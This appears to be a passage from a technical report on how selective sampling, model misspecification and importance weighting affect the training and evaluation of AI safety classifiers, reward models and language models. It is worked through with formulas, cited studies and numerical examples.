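
$$A_p=\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat f-\bar f)(\bar f-f^*)\big].$$

The first term is the misspecification error, which no choice of data can reduce. The second measures how far the trained model is from the best available model. The cross term $A_p$ is positive when the two errors tend to add up and negative when they partly cancel.

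For the line fitted to the ends, the three terms are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, which sum to 1/30. The cross term is always zero when a linear model is compared with the best linear fit, because $\bar f$ already includes any pattern that a line could follow, leaving none in the remainder. It can be nonzero for other kinds of model. With the lopsided model, the terms are 0.0025, 0.1936 and 0.044, so the cross term accounts for nearly a fifth of the error.

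Developers cannot compute $A_p$, since it depends on the truth and on the inputs that users will send. Tang and colleagues therefore also derive a bound using $A_q$, the same average taken over the training distribution. A negative value is good news for $A_p$ but bad news for $A_q$. To see why, expand the training error in the same way and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_q(\hat f-\bar f)^2=\big[R_q(\hat f)-R_q(\bar f)\big]-2A_q,$$

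where $R_q$ is the mean squared distance from the truth on the training distribution. Training picks the model that fits the selected data best, so with enough labels the bracket is zero or negative. The left side is a square and cannot be negative. It follows that $A_q$ is zero or negative too, and that the trained model's squared distance from $\bar f$ is at most $-2A_q$. The more negative $A_q$ is, the further training may have moved the model away from the one the developer wants.

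In both cases, a negative value means that the trained model tends to lie on the same side of $\bar f$ as the truth. On the inputs that users send, this reduces the error, provided the model does not overshoot. On the selected inputs, it shows that training has moved the model towards the truth, which makes a misspecified model less accurate elsewhere. For the lopsided model, $A_q$ is about −0.002, because the model improved slightly on the attacks, and $A_p$ is 0.022, because it became much worse on ordinary requests.

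Tang and colleagues' bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ and has the form

$$R_p(\hat f)\le C\left(B^2+\frac{c\,M^2\log(N/\delta)}{n}-k\,A_q\right).$$

$B$ is the largest error of $\bar f$ on any input, $M$ is a limit on the size of the outputs, and $N$ is the number of candidate models. The constants are $k=2$ and $c=224/3$ if $A_q$ is negative, and $k=\sqrt3$ and $c=128/3$ otherwise. The minus sign before $A_q$ comes from the reversal just derived.

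In their verbal explanation, Tang and colleagues describe the two errors as partly offsetting each other where $\bar f$ lies between the truth and the trained model, but under this algebra the errors add up there. For example, if the truth is 0, the best available model ($\bar f$) gives 1 and the trained model gives 2, each error is 1 and the total error is 2.

The bound is also less useful than it looks. A positive $A_q$ would lower it, but $A_q$ is positive only when the trained model fits the training distribution worse than $\bar f$ does. This can happen only by chance in a limited sample, so the benefit fades as labels accumulate. When $A_q$ is negative and labels are unlimited, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound: the trained model's error on the training distribution is at most $B^2$, so its error in use is at most $CB^2$, with no cross term. Tang and colleagues use their bound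 to motivate a new rule for choosing examples, but acknowledge that they have not established how tight it is.

### Simulated experiments

In real data, misspecification is hard to separate from other problems. Sloman and colleagues therefore simulated the whole process, using a program that chose each input by expected information gain. In their main simulations, the true function was a quadratic with random coefficients, and inputs between 0 and 100 were equally common in use. They ran 1,000 experiments with 100 labels each.

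With a quadratic or cubic model, choosing informative inputs reduced the loss faster than random sampling, and both approached the same final loss. With a straight-line model, informative inputs led to a worse final model than random ones. Sloman and colleagues call this active learning bias and measure it as the percentage by which the loss exceeds the lowest loss the model could achieve.

Sloman and colleagues defined the degree of misspecification as the average divergence between the truth and the best-fitting line. The bias grew with it, and a shorter version of their paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two. In linear regression with known noise, the expected information gain depends only on the positions of the inputs and not on the labels. The program would therefore have chosen the same inputs however curved the truth was, although the researchers had expected a more mistaken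 model to choose worse ones. The same inputs produce a larger error when the line fits worse. In the earlier example, doubling the height of the curve would make the extra error four times as large.

Another simulation more closely resembles how developers learn what people want. Simulated people chose between no change and a gamble that could win or lose them money. The model was based on expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. The simulated people followed that theory in some experiments and cumulative prospect theory in others. Cumulative prospect theory describes real choices better, and it allows people to feel losses more strongly than gains and to distort probabilities.

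The program could ask about any of 200 gambles, and the test covered all of them equally. When the model's theory was right, it reached the best achievable predictions sooner with informative questions than with random ones. When the theory was wrong, informative questions made its predictions systematically worse. Greater misspecification again generally led to more bias, though the relationship was weaker than with the straight line. The model and the truth were both reasonable theories of the same behaviour, so selecting informative examples can hurt even a model that isn't absurdly simple.

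Sloman and colleagues also found that the bias almost disappeared if the model assumed much more noise than there was. In the straight-line simulations, they raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000. The higher value could have reduced the bias by changing which inputs the program chose, so they repeated the test using inputs chosen under the lower value. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, which rules out better inputs as the main explanation.

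They correctly attribute the improvement to the model's wider predictions, which overlap more with the truth, but part of it comes from the scoring. The loss was the negative log likelihood under the model's own assumed noise. With ten times the standard deviation, a given error in the line adds a hundredth as much to the loss, so the loss can improve even if the line does not. In the earlier example, the labels at the ends would lead to $y=x$ however much noise the model assumed. Assuming more noise makes a model less confident in its mistakes, which is useful when someone acts on its stated uncertainty, but it also reduces what the model can learn from limited data.

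To address the cause, they also suggest testing whether the model fits, using a more flexible one, or reserving some labels for inputs that the selection rule would not have chosen.

### Which safety models are misspecified?

The risk is clearest for small classifiers that flag risky messages. Suppose a crude classifier detects only whether a message contains a violent verb, so it gives every message with one the same score. A red-team set contains 500 threats with such a verb and 50 harmless questions like the one about killing a Python process. The best score for this set is a 91% chance of being risky. But 100,000 real messages might contain 10 such threats and 990 such questions, for which the right score is 1%.

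Each message's correct label is the same in both settings. The classifier cannot tell the threats from the programming questions, so it gives both the same score, and the mix of training examples determines that score. A model that reads the whole sentence could learn the difference from either set, given enough examples. Real classifiers use many more features, but a small one will still fail to make some distinctions for the same reason.

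Reward models have a different limitation, which is that they usually give each response a single score. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Suppose most labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when groups of labelers have different priorities. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If most of the comparisons are between A and B or between B and C, the reward model will rank A first and C last, but a different mix of comparisons could reverse that.

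Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO implicitly fits the closest match to people's true preferences that the language model can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the model cannot express the true preferences, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

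Their example has three possible responses, worth 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, training increases $\theta$, because people mostly prefer the response worth 2. This also makes the best response less likely, since the same parameter controls both. At $\theta=0.1$, the average value has fallen from 2 to about 1.97. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, training would instead decrease $\theta$ and favour the best response. The labels follow people's true preferences in both cases, and unlimited data would not change either outcome.

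The sources disagree about whether large language models are expressive enough to avoid misspecification. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models make most problems approximately well-specified. Gopalan and colleagues point out that even a large model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every possible pattern of preferences. Gopalan and colleagues are strictly right, but the damage depends on the size of the unavoidable error, which is probably small in a large model for most of the distinctions that matter in safety.

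Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that even RoBERTa, a much smaller model, had spare capacity. Adding ordinary data to the questions written to fool a model removed the harm those questions did to performance on Google searches, though not on the 12 other datasets. RoBERTa could evidently learn both kinds of question, so its worse performance on the searches seems due more to poor coverage than to misspecification.

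Fine-tuning can also restrict a model that is expressive in principle, because developers often adjust only a small share of the parameters, stop after a few passes through the data or penalise large departures from the original model. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that even a flexible model can be misspecified when the true function changes more abruptly than the functions the model can represent. Safety policies often have sharp boundaries of this kind, since changing one word can turn a chemistry question into a request for help with a weapon.

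A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, which is another problem that Ge and colleagues' theorem does not cover, because it assumes that the data determine one best set of parameters. The quadratic with labels only at the two ends had a similar problem. It could represent the true curve, but the data could not distinguish that curve from others. A language model fine-tuned only on attacks might handle all of them correctly, while the data leave open how it should answer the Python question. Its answer then depends on its earlier training and the details of the fine-tuning method.

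Including ordinary requests in the training set helps with both problems, because it also limits the density ratio that multiplies any misspecification error. If half the examples are ordinary requests that resemble real traffic, the ratio on those requests is about 2, whereas it has no limit if the set contains no ordinary requests.

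## How do importance weights correct for selective sampling, and what do they cost?

Including ordinary requests in a training set limits the density ratio but does not make the set representative. A developer can correct the remaining difference by multiplying each example's loss by an importance weight, which makes underrepresented inputs count for more and overrepresented inputs count for less. This removes the bias but adds noise. In safety work, it can also defeat the purpose of collecting attacks by reducing their influence on training.

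### Why the weighted average is unbiased

Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$. If the examples come from $q$, weighting each loss by $p/q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ell(x)].$$

The $q(x)$ cancels, leaving the average over the inputs that users send. This method works only if the correct responses are the same in both settings, as covariate shift assumes. It also needs $q$ to be above zero wherever $p$ is, because weights can't make up for inputs that are never sampled.

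In the example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the mixed design put half the labels at the two ends and spread the other half evenly, like the inputs in use. The correct weights are 0 for the labels at the ends and 2 for the others. With unlimited labels, weighting gives the best available straight line and reduces the error from 1/80 to 1/180. But it also discards half the labels, so the added error from noise rises from $1.5\,\sigma^2/n$ to $4\,\sigma^2/n$. The weighted line is therefore better only when $n$ is above $360\sigma^2$. Spreading all the labels evenly from the start would have been better still, giving the same error with unlimited labels and half the added error from noise.

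### Choosing labels from a stream

In active learning the developer controls $q$, so the weights are easy to calculate as long as the selection rule gives each input a probability. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, do this for inputs that arrive one at a time. For each input $x_t$, their algorithm uses the labels collected so far to compute a selection probability $\pi_t$. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with that probability. On heads it buys the label and stores it with the weight $1/\pi_t$, and on tails it moves on. After $T$ inputs, the estimated loss of a candidate model $h$ is

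$$\hat L_T(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{\pi_t}\,L(h(x_t),y_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Since $Q_t$ equals $\pi_t$ on average, the estimate is unbiased. A message with a 5% chance of selection gets a weight of 20, so it also stands for 19 similar messages that the algorithm passed over.

If $\pi_t$ never falls below some minimum $\pi_{\min}$, the algorithm converges to the best available model even when every available model is misspecified. However, it may need up to $2/\pi_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is 200 times as many with a minimum of 0.1.

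Beygelzimer and colleagues' main selection rule avoids this problem. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate models that are still plausible and sets $\pi_t$ to the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on $x_t$. If that difference is 0.3, the message has a 30% chance of being selected and a weight of about 3.3, so the weighted difference is at most 1. Weights are large only when the candidates nearly agree, so they multiply only small differences. With this rule, the algorithm never needs many more labels than supervised learning and may need far fewer.

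The algorithm saves fewer labels when the model is badly misspecified. If the best candidate has an average loss of 5%, the algorithm may have to keep labelling a share of the stream roughly proportional to that 5%, however long it runs. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that no active learner can avoid this in the worst case.

### Choosing labels from a fixed pool

Safety teams often have a fixed pool, such as a month of logged messages, and label each message at most once. If the pool starts with $N$ messages and $q_m$ is the probability of the $m$th choice at the time the team makes it, then $1/(Nq_m)$ is the right weight for the first choice. That message then leaves the pool, so using the same formula for the second choice gives an average that omits the first message's loss.

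Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, solve this by adding the missing losses back. If $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$th message chosen, each choice gives an unbiased estimate

$$a_m=\frac{\ell_m}{N q_m}+\frac1N\sum_{t<m}\ell_t.$$

The average of these estimates over $M$ labels is the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. It gives early labels extra weight because each label reappears in every later estimate. With 10 messages and two labels chosen completely at random, the first label gets a weight of 1.1 and the second gets 0.9, although they differ only in their order.

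The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this effect. It averages $v_m\ell_m$. The weight $v_m$ starts from $u_m$, which is the chance that a random draw from the remaining messages would have picked this one, divided by the chance it actually had:

$$u_m=\frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m},\qquad v_m=u_m+\frac{M-m}{N-m}\,(1-u_m).$$

The added term pulls each weight towards 1, more strongly for earlier labels.

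Suppose a developer draws two labels from a pool of 10, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. The weights are

$$u_1=\frac{1/10}{0.4}=0.25,\qquad v_1=0.25+\tfrac19(1-0.25)\approx0.33,$$

$$u_2=\frac{1/9}{0.05}\approx2.22,\qquad v_2=u_2+\tfrac08(1-u_2)\approx2.22.$$

If the model's losses on the two messages are 0.9 and 0.1, the unweighted average is 0.5 and the LURE estimate is about 0.26. Selecting messages at random or labelling the whole pool makes every LURE weight equal to 1.

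A good selection rule can make the weighted estimate more precise than one from a random sample. Suppose the developer could choose messages with probabilities proportional to their losses. The first weighted loss would then be

$$\frac{\ell_1}{N q_1}=\frac{\ell_1}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\ell_1}=\frac1N\sum_i \ell_i,$$

where the sum runs over the whole pool. One label would give the exact pool average, whichever message came up. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so practical methods predict them with a surrogate, usually a cheaper model. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for evaluation, but in training it improved linear regression and slightly hurt most of their neural networks.

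Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used LURE to estimate the losses of several versions of Llama 2 on text classification. For a given number of labels, the error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. The method failed in one case, on a set of film reviews, because some of the labels were wrong. It no longer failed once the researchers removed the 136 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, two-thirds of which were mislabelled. An accurate surrogate gives a mislabelled review a low selection probability, because it predicts that the model will classify the review correctly. If the review is selected anyway, its large loss gets a large weight in the estimate.

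Surrogates can also be wrong about the model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that wrote free-form answers and found that two versions of LURE did no better than random sampling. The surrogate often gave low selection probabilities to questions that were difficult for the larger model, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate. Dividing the pool into five groups by the surrogate's uncertainty and sampling randomly within each worked better, cutting the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. All questions in a group share a weight, so a mistake about one question distorts the estimate much less.

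A developer who has an automatic judge can use its scores to reduce the noise further. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the judge scores every item in the pool. For each item that also gets a true label, the method calculates the difference between the loss implied by the judge's score and the pool average of that loss. It subtracts a multiple of this difference from the true loss, then applies the LURE weights. The differences average zero over the pool, so the subtraction adds no bias if the multiple is fixed in advance. With the best multiple, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance.

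### Recording the selection probabilities

All these weights depend on each example's probability of selection at the time it was chosen. Retraining the model after every batch changes the scores, so a developer could reconstruct an old probability only with the exact model, pool and order of earlier choices. Storing the probability with each label is much simpler, and it remains useful if another team later uses the labels to train or test a different model.

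Many active learning rules simply take the highest-scoring example. Its selection probability is then 1 and every other example's is 0, so weights can't correct for the examples left out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to turn such rules into usable probabilities. One is the softmax function, which makes the probability of choosing example $i$ proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$, where $s_i$ is its score and $\tau$ is a temperature set by the developer. If two messages are scored by entropy, at 1 bit and 0.011 bits, softmax is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring message at a temperature of 1, and about 140 times as likely at 0.2.

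The other option is to choose a message at random a small share of the time and the top message otherwise. With a 10% random share and a pool of 10, the top message has a 0.91 probability of being chosen and each of the others has a 0.01 probability. If the developer plans to buy two labels, the LURE weight on the first message chosen is 0.21 if it is the top message and 9 if it is any other.

The random share also limits how large the weights can get. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance that doubles when the minimum selection probability halves. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, describes a similar safeguard called a defensive mixture, in which a share $\alpha$ of the sample comes from the target distribution itself. The weight is then

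$$\frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(x)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

A training set with 10% random traffic therefore has no weight above 10, whatever the rest of it contains.

### How unequal weights add noise

Suppose attacks make up 1% of traffic and half of a 1,000-example training set, and the examples of each kind otherwise resemble those in traffic. Each attack should get a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$, and each ordinary request $0.99/0.5=1.98$. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

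$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(500\times0.02+500\times1.98)^2}{500\times0.02^2+500\times1.98^2}\approx510.$$

The weighted set is about as good as 510 random messages, because the 500 ordinary requests do nearly all the work.

This formula assumes that losses vary equally across inputs. Owen warns that in practice the losses are linked to the weights, and in safety testing this link can make the weighted estimate much more precise. Suppose the model fails on 10% of attacks and never on ordinary requests, so its failure rate in traffic is 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain one failure on average, and the standard error of the estimate would be as large as the rate itself. The weighted estimate from a set with 500 attacks has a standard error of only 13% of the rate, which a random sample would need about 55,000 messages to match. For over-refusal,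 which affects only ordinary requests, the same set gives only about as much precision as 500 random messages.

A poor choice of $q$ can leave a very small effective sample. Owen's example estimates the chance that a software project of ten tasks will take more than 70 days, which happened in only two of 10,000 ordinary simulations. Making every task four times as long on average produced many more delays, but the 10,000 weighted simulations had an effective sample size of just 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, which determine the finishing date in the original plan, gave a variance about 1,200 times lower than without importance sampling, using 200,000 simulations.

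Weighting is especially wasteful when the model is well-specified. In Ge and colleagues' example, a shift of 10 standard deviations only doubled the number of labels that unweighted training needed. With importance weights, a shift of $r$ standard deviations multiplies the effective sample size by $e^{-r^2}$. A shift of two standard deviations would reduce 10,000 labels to the equivalent of about 183, and a shift of 10 would leave essentially none.

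The same problem makes it impractical to weight each message by its exact wording. Owen cites a result showing that the number of samples needed grows roughly as $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the selected distribution. If each word adds 0.1 to the divergence, a 100-word message reaches 10, and the developer needs roughly 22,000 examples. Weighting by a few broad features, such as whether a message is an attack, keeps the divergence small but corrects only for those features.

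### Making the weights less extreme

Self-normalising means dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of examples. In the earlier LURE example, the two weights add up to about 2.56. If the model failed on both messages, with a loss of 1 on each, dividing by two would give an impossible failure rate of 128%, while dividing by 2.56 gives 100%. Self-normalising is also useful when the developer knows the weights only up to a constant factor. It introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

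Clipping caps the weights. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a rule, due to Ionides, that limits each weight to $\sqrt n$ times the average. In the software example, the largest of the 10,000 weights was about 4,300 times the average, and the rule would cut it to 100 times. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that this biases the largest weights downward and proposes replacing them with values from a smooth curve fitted to the upper tail, which usually causes less bias.

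Either method needs care in safety testing, because the largest weights belong to messages that the selection rule scored as unpromising. A failure on one of these messages may represent many similar failures in traffic. If its correct weight is 200 and the ceiling is 20, the estimate includes only a tenth of those failures.

Shimodaira's partial weighting raises each ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that, for large samples, full weighting is best if the model is misspecified and no weighting is best if the model is correctly specified. For moderate samples the best $\lambda$ lies in between, and Shimodaira selects it by estimating the loss the model will have in use. A simpler approach is to decide how much precision to give up and set $\lambda$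 accordingly. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) chooses the $\lambda$ that leaves an effective sample size equal to 30% of the test set, and for its data that $\lambda$ is about 0.36.

In the attack example, raising the weights to the power of 0.5 changes them to 0.14 and 1.41. The effective sample size rises from 510 to about 600, and the attacks' share of the total weight rises from 1% to 9%.

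*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) also describes relative weighting, which replaces $q$ in the denominator with a mixture of $p$ and $q$. If a share $\lambda$ of the mixture is $p$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. The formula is the same as for a defensive mixture, but here the developer has not collected any extra examples from $p$, so limiting the weights introduces bias.

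### Estimating the weights afterwards

Red-teamers who write prompts by hand leave no selection probabilities to record. The developer can still estimate $p/q$ by training a classifier to tell ordinary traffic from the red-team set. Neither sample needs safety labels for this. If the classifier sees $n_p$ traffic messages and $n_q$ red-team messages, and $c(x)$ is the probability it gives that $x$ came from traffic, then

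$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}=\frac{n_p\,p(x)}{n_q\,q(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

With 10,000 traffic messages and 1,000 red-team messages, a message that the classifier gives a 50% probability of coming from traffic gets a weight of 0.1. At 99.9% the weight is about 100, and at 99.99% it is about 1,000, so a tiny error in the classifier's confidence can change a weight tenfold. The problem is worst when the two sources are easy to tell apart, as they will be if the red-team prompts follow a few templates. Kimura and Hino confirm that estimates of the density ratio become much less accurate when the distributions are far apart. One remedy they describe is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two, estimate the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiply the results.

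The least-squares method of Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) estimates the ratio directly, without a classifier. It looks for a function $\hat r$ with the smallest average squared distance from the true ratio $r=p/q$ on the selected data. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q(\hat r-r)^2=\mathbb{E}_q\,\hat r^2-2\,\mathbb{E}_p\,\hat r+\text{constant},$$

because weighting $\hat r$ by $p/q$ turns an average over $q$ into an average over $p$. The developer can estimate both averages from the two samples.

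Estimated weights can give less noisy results than exact ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports simulations with 2,000 labelled examples, in which the general form of the shift was known. Estimating the ratio from a separate sample of the selected distribution made the results noisier than using the true ratio. Estimating it from the inputs of the labelled examples themselves made them no noisier with an equal number of target inputs, and less noisy with four times as many. This is possible because weights estimated from the sample can also correct its chance imbalances. If a plan to draw half attacks happens to produce 520 in 1,000, weights based on the actual count still give attacks exactly 1% of the total weight.

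When a language model generates the examples, the developer may not need to estimate the ratio. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. It samples responses from an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones more often, and uses importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate. Both models assign a probability to every response, so the developer can calculate the ratio exactly.

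### What the weighted set should represent

With exact weights, the 500 attacks in the training set carry 1% of the total weight, the same share as the roughly ten attacks in a random sample of 1,000 messages. The extra attacks still help, because the model can learn how to respond to attacks much more precisely from 500 labels than from ten. But if the model has to trade errors on attacks against errors on ordinary requests, training will balance the two as though nobody had collected extra attacks, and the developer loses the added emphasis on attacks.

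Training on the set without weights is also equivalent to training on traffic while counting an error on an attack 99 times as heavily as an error on an ordinary request. This is because attacks are 50 times as common in the set as in traffic, and ordinary requests are about half as common. The developer probably never chose that ratio, which follows from making half the examples attacks. If attacks were one message in 1,000 of traffic, the same set would produce a ratio of 999.

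The better course is to choose the ratio deliberately, by combining frequency with harm. Let $h(x)$ be the cost of an error on input $x$. The target and the corresponding weights are

$$R_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[h(x)\,\ell(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{h(x)\,p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The table applies this to the 1,000-example set.

| Cost of an error on an attack, relative to an ordinary request | Attacks' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
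|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 510 |
| 10 | 9% | 600 |
| 99 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 598 |

Partial weighting with a power of 0.5 gives almost the same result as a cost ratio of 10. In this example, any power between 0 and 1 is equivalent to some cost ratio between 99 and 1, so a developer who picks a power only to reduce noise is also deciding how much harm counts. The table also shows that an even split wastes the fewest labels when the true cost ratio is about 99. At a ratio of 10, a set with 9% attacks would need no weights.

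Estimates of harm are much rougher than estimates of frequency. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates the expected annual damages from a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted material. It multiplies a failure rate of 0.6%, an attack frequency of about 1%, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600, which gives roughly $14,000 a year. With the paper's high-severity figure of $2.9 million in damages, the result would be about 90 times as large. Copyright damages have a legal scale, but a developer weighing help with a weapon against a refused programming question also has to make a moral judgement.

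Some developers already weight training examples by severity, though with much smaller ratios. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) trains models on air-traffic messages and multiplies the loss by 2.0 for extreme cases and 0.7 for messages with no error, a ratio of less than three. These multipliers apply to each example, so the total emphasis on each kind of message also depends on its share of the training set.

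The frequency of attacks may also change after release. If one kind of attack works, more people will probably try it, so weights based on last month's traffic can understate the danger.

For a classifier, the developer can leave the severity of harm out of the training weights and use it to set the threshold for flagging a message. If missing a threat is $h$ times as bad as flagging a harmless message, the developer should flag any message whose chance of being a threat is above $1/(1+h)$. With $h=99$, the threshold is 1%. The crude classifier that detects only violent verbs should give messages containing them a score of exactly 1% in traffic, so at that ratio flagging them all is as bad as flagging none. A chat model that writes replies usually has no such threshold, so its developer has to account for the severity of harm through the weights or the mix of training examples.

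## Why do importance weights often do little in large neural networks?

Choosing a cost ratio is useful only if changing the importance weights changes the trained model. Changing them usually does affect a straight line fitted to a curve, because the line can't fit every point and the weights determine where the errors fall. But a network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. It then has no training errors to trade off, and after long enough training, very different importance weights can lead to nearly the same model.

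### Weights as a shift in the margin

Suppose a classifier gives each message a score, which should be positive for attacks and negative for harmless requests. The margin $m$ of a training example is its score, with the sign reversed for harmless requests, so it is positive whenever the classifier is right. The exponential loss is $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)},$$

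which is the loss the example would have if its margin were smaller by $\log w$. A weight of 100 therefore shifts the margin by only 4.6. Much the same is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. With two classes it equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is very close to $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large.

A shift of 4.6 matters a lot when margins are around 1 but very little when they are around 100. Once a network classifies every example correctly, training can always reduce the loss further by scaling up the network's scores, so the margins keep growing as long as training continues.

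Two training examples are enough to show this. Suppose an attack at $x=1$ has a weight of 100, a harmless request at $x=-1$ has a weight of 1, and the classifier's score is $ax+b$. If $a$ and $b$ start at zero and training takes small steps, the margins after training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate) are $\log(1+200t)$ for the attack and $\log(1+2t)$ for the harmless request. With equal weights, the boundary (where the score is zero) would be at $x=0$, halfway between the examples.

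| Training time | Margin of the attack | Margin of the harmless request | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.3 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 14.5 | 9.9 | −0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.1 | 14.5 | −0.14 |

The gap between the margins settles at 4.6 while both margins grow, so the boundary drifts back towards the middle. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes, training eventually leads to the same boundary whatever the positive weights. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.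 The weights can still affect the model for a very long time before it gets close to that boundary.

### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first reported that the effect of importance weights fades during training in practical networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting.

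Networks trained with different weights also tended to label individual images the same way. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine training runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings produced the same label for a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point matched 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable because voting removes some of the randomness, but the weights evidently made little difference.

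Byrd and Lipton tested whether the weights failed here only because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart in principle, which leaves nothing to trade off. They gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, and the weights still had little effect because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

Importance weights kept some of their effect in networks trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, probably because the penalty stops the margins from growing indefinitely. They also kept some effect in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect. Byrd and Lipton object to relying on the L2 penalty because a developer would be using it to set the strength of the correction, and it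 has no obvious connection to the difference between training data and traffic.

Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This may be because the maximum-margin boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how many copies of each there are. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, so the effect of repeating the same attacks should fade as the effect of weighting them does, but adding new attacks or removing old ones can move the boundary permanently.

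### A proof for very wide networks

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group the model handles worst. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.

Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. If $q_i$ is the current weight of example $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, each training step is

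$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\big(\theta_t\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Each step changes the parameters by some combination of the training inputs $x_i$. The importance weights affect how much of each input goes into the combination, but they cannot add a new direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable set of parameters fits every label exactly, so training that drives the error to zero must end there, whatever the weights were. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that adapts the weights all converged to the same parameters.

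For neural networks, there is a proof that weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point lead to nearly the same predictions, with a gap that vanishes as the network gets wider. The proof assumes squared loss, a fully connected network, a small learning rate, importance weights that settle at positive values, and training that continues indefinitely. It also requires the network to behave almost like a linear model throughout training, which very wide networks do but ordinary ones may not.

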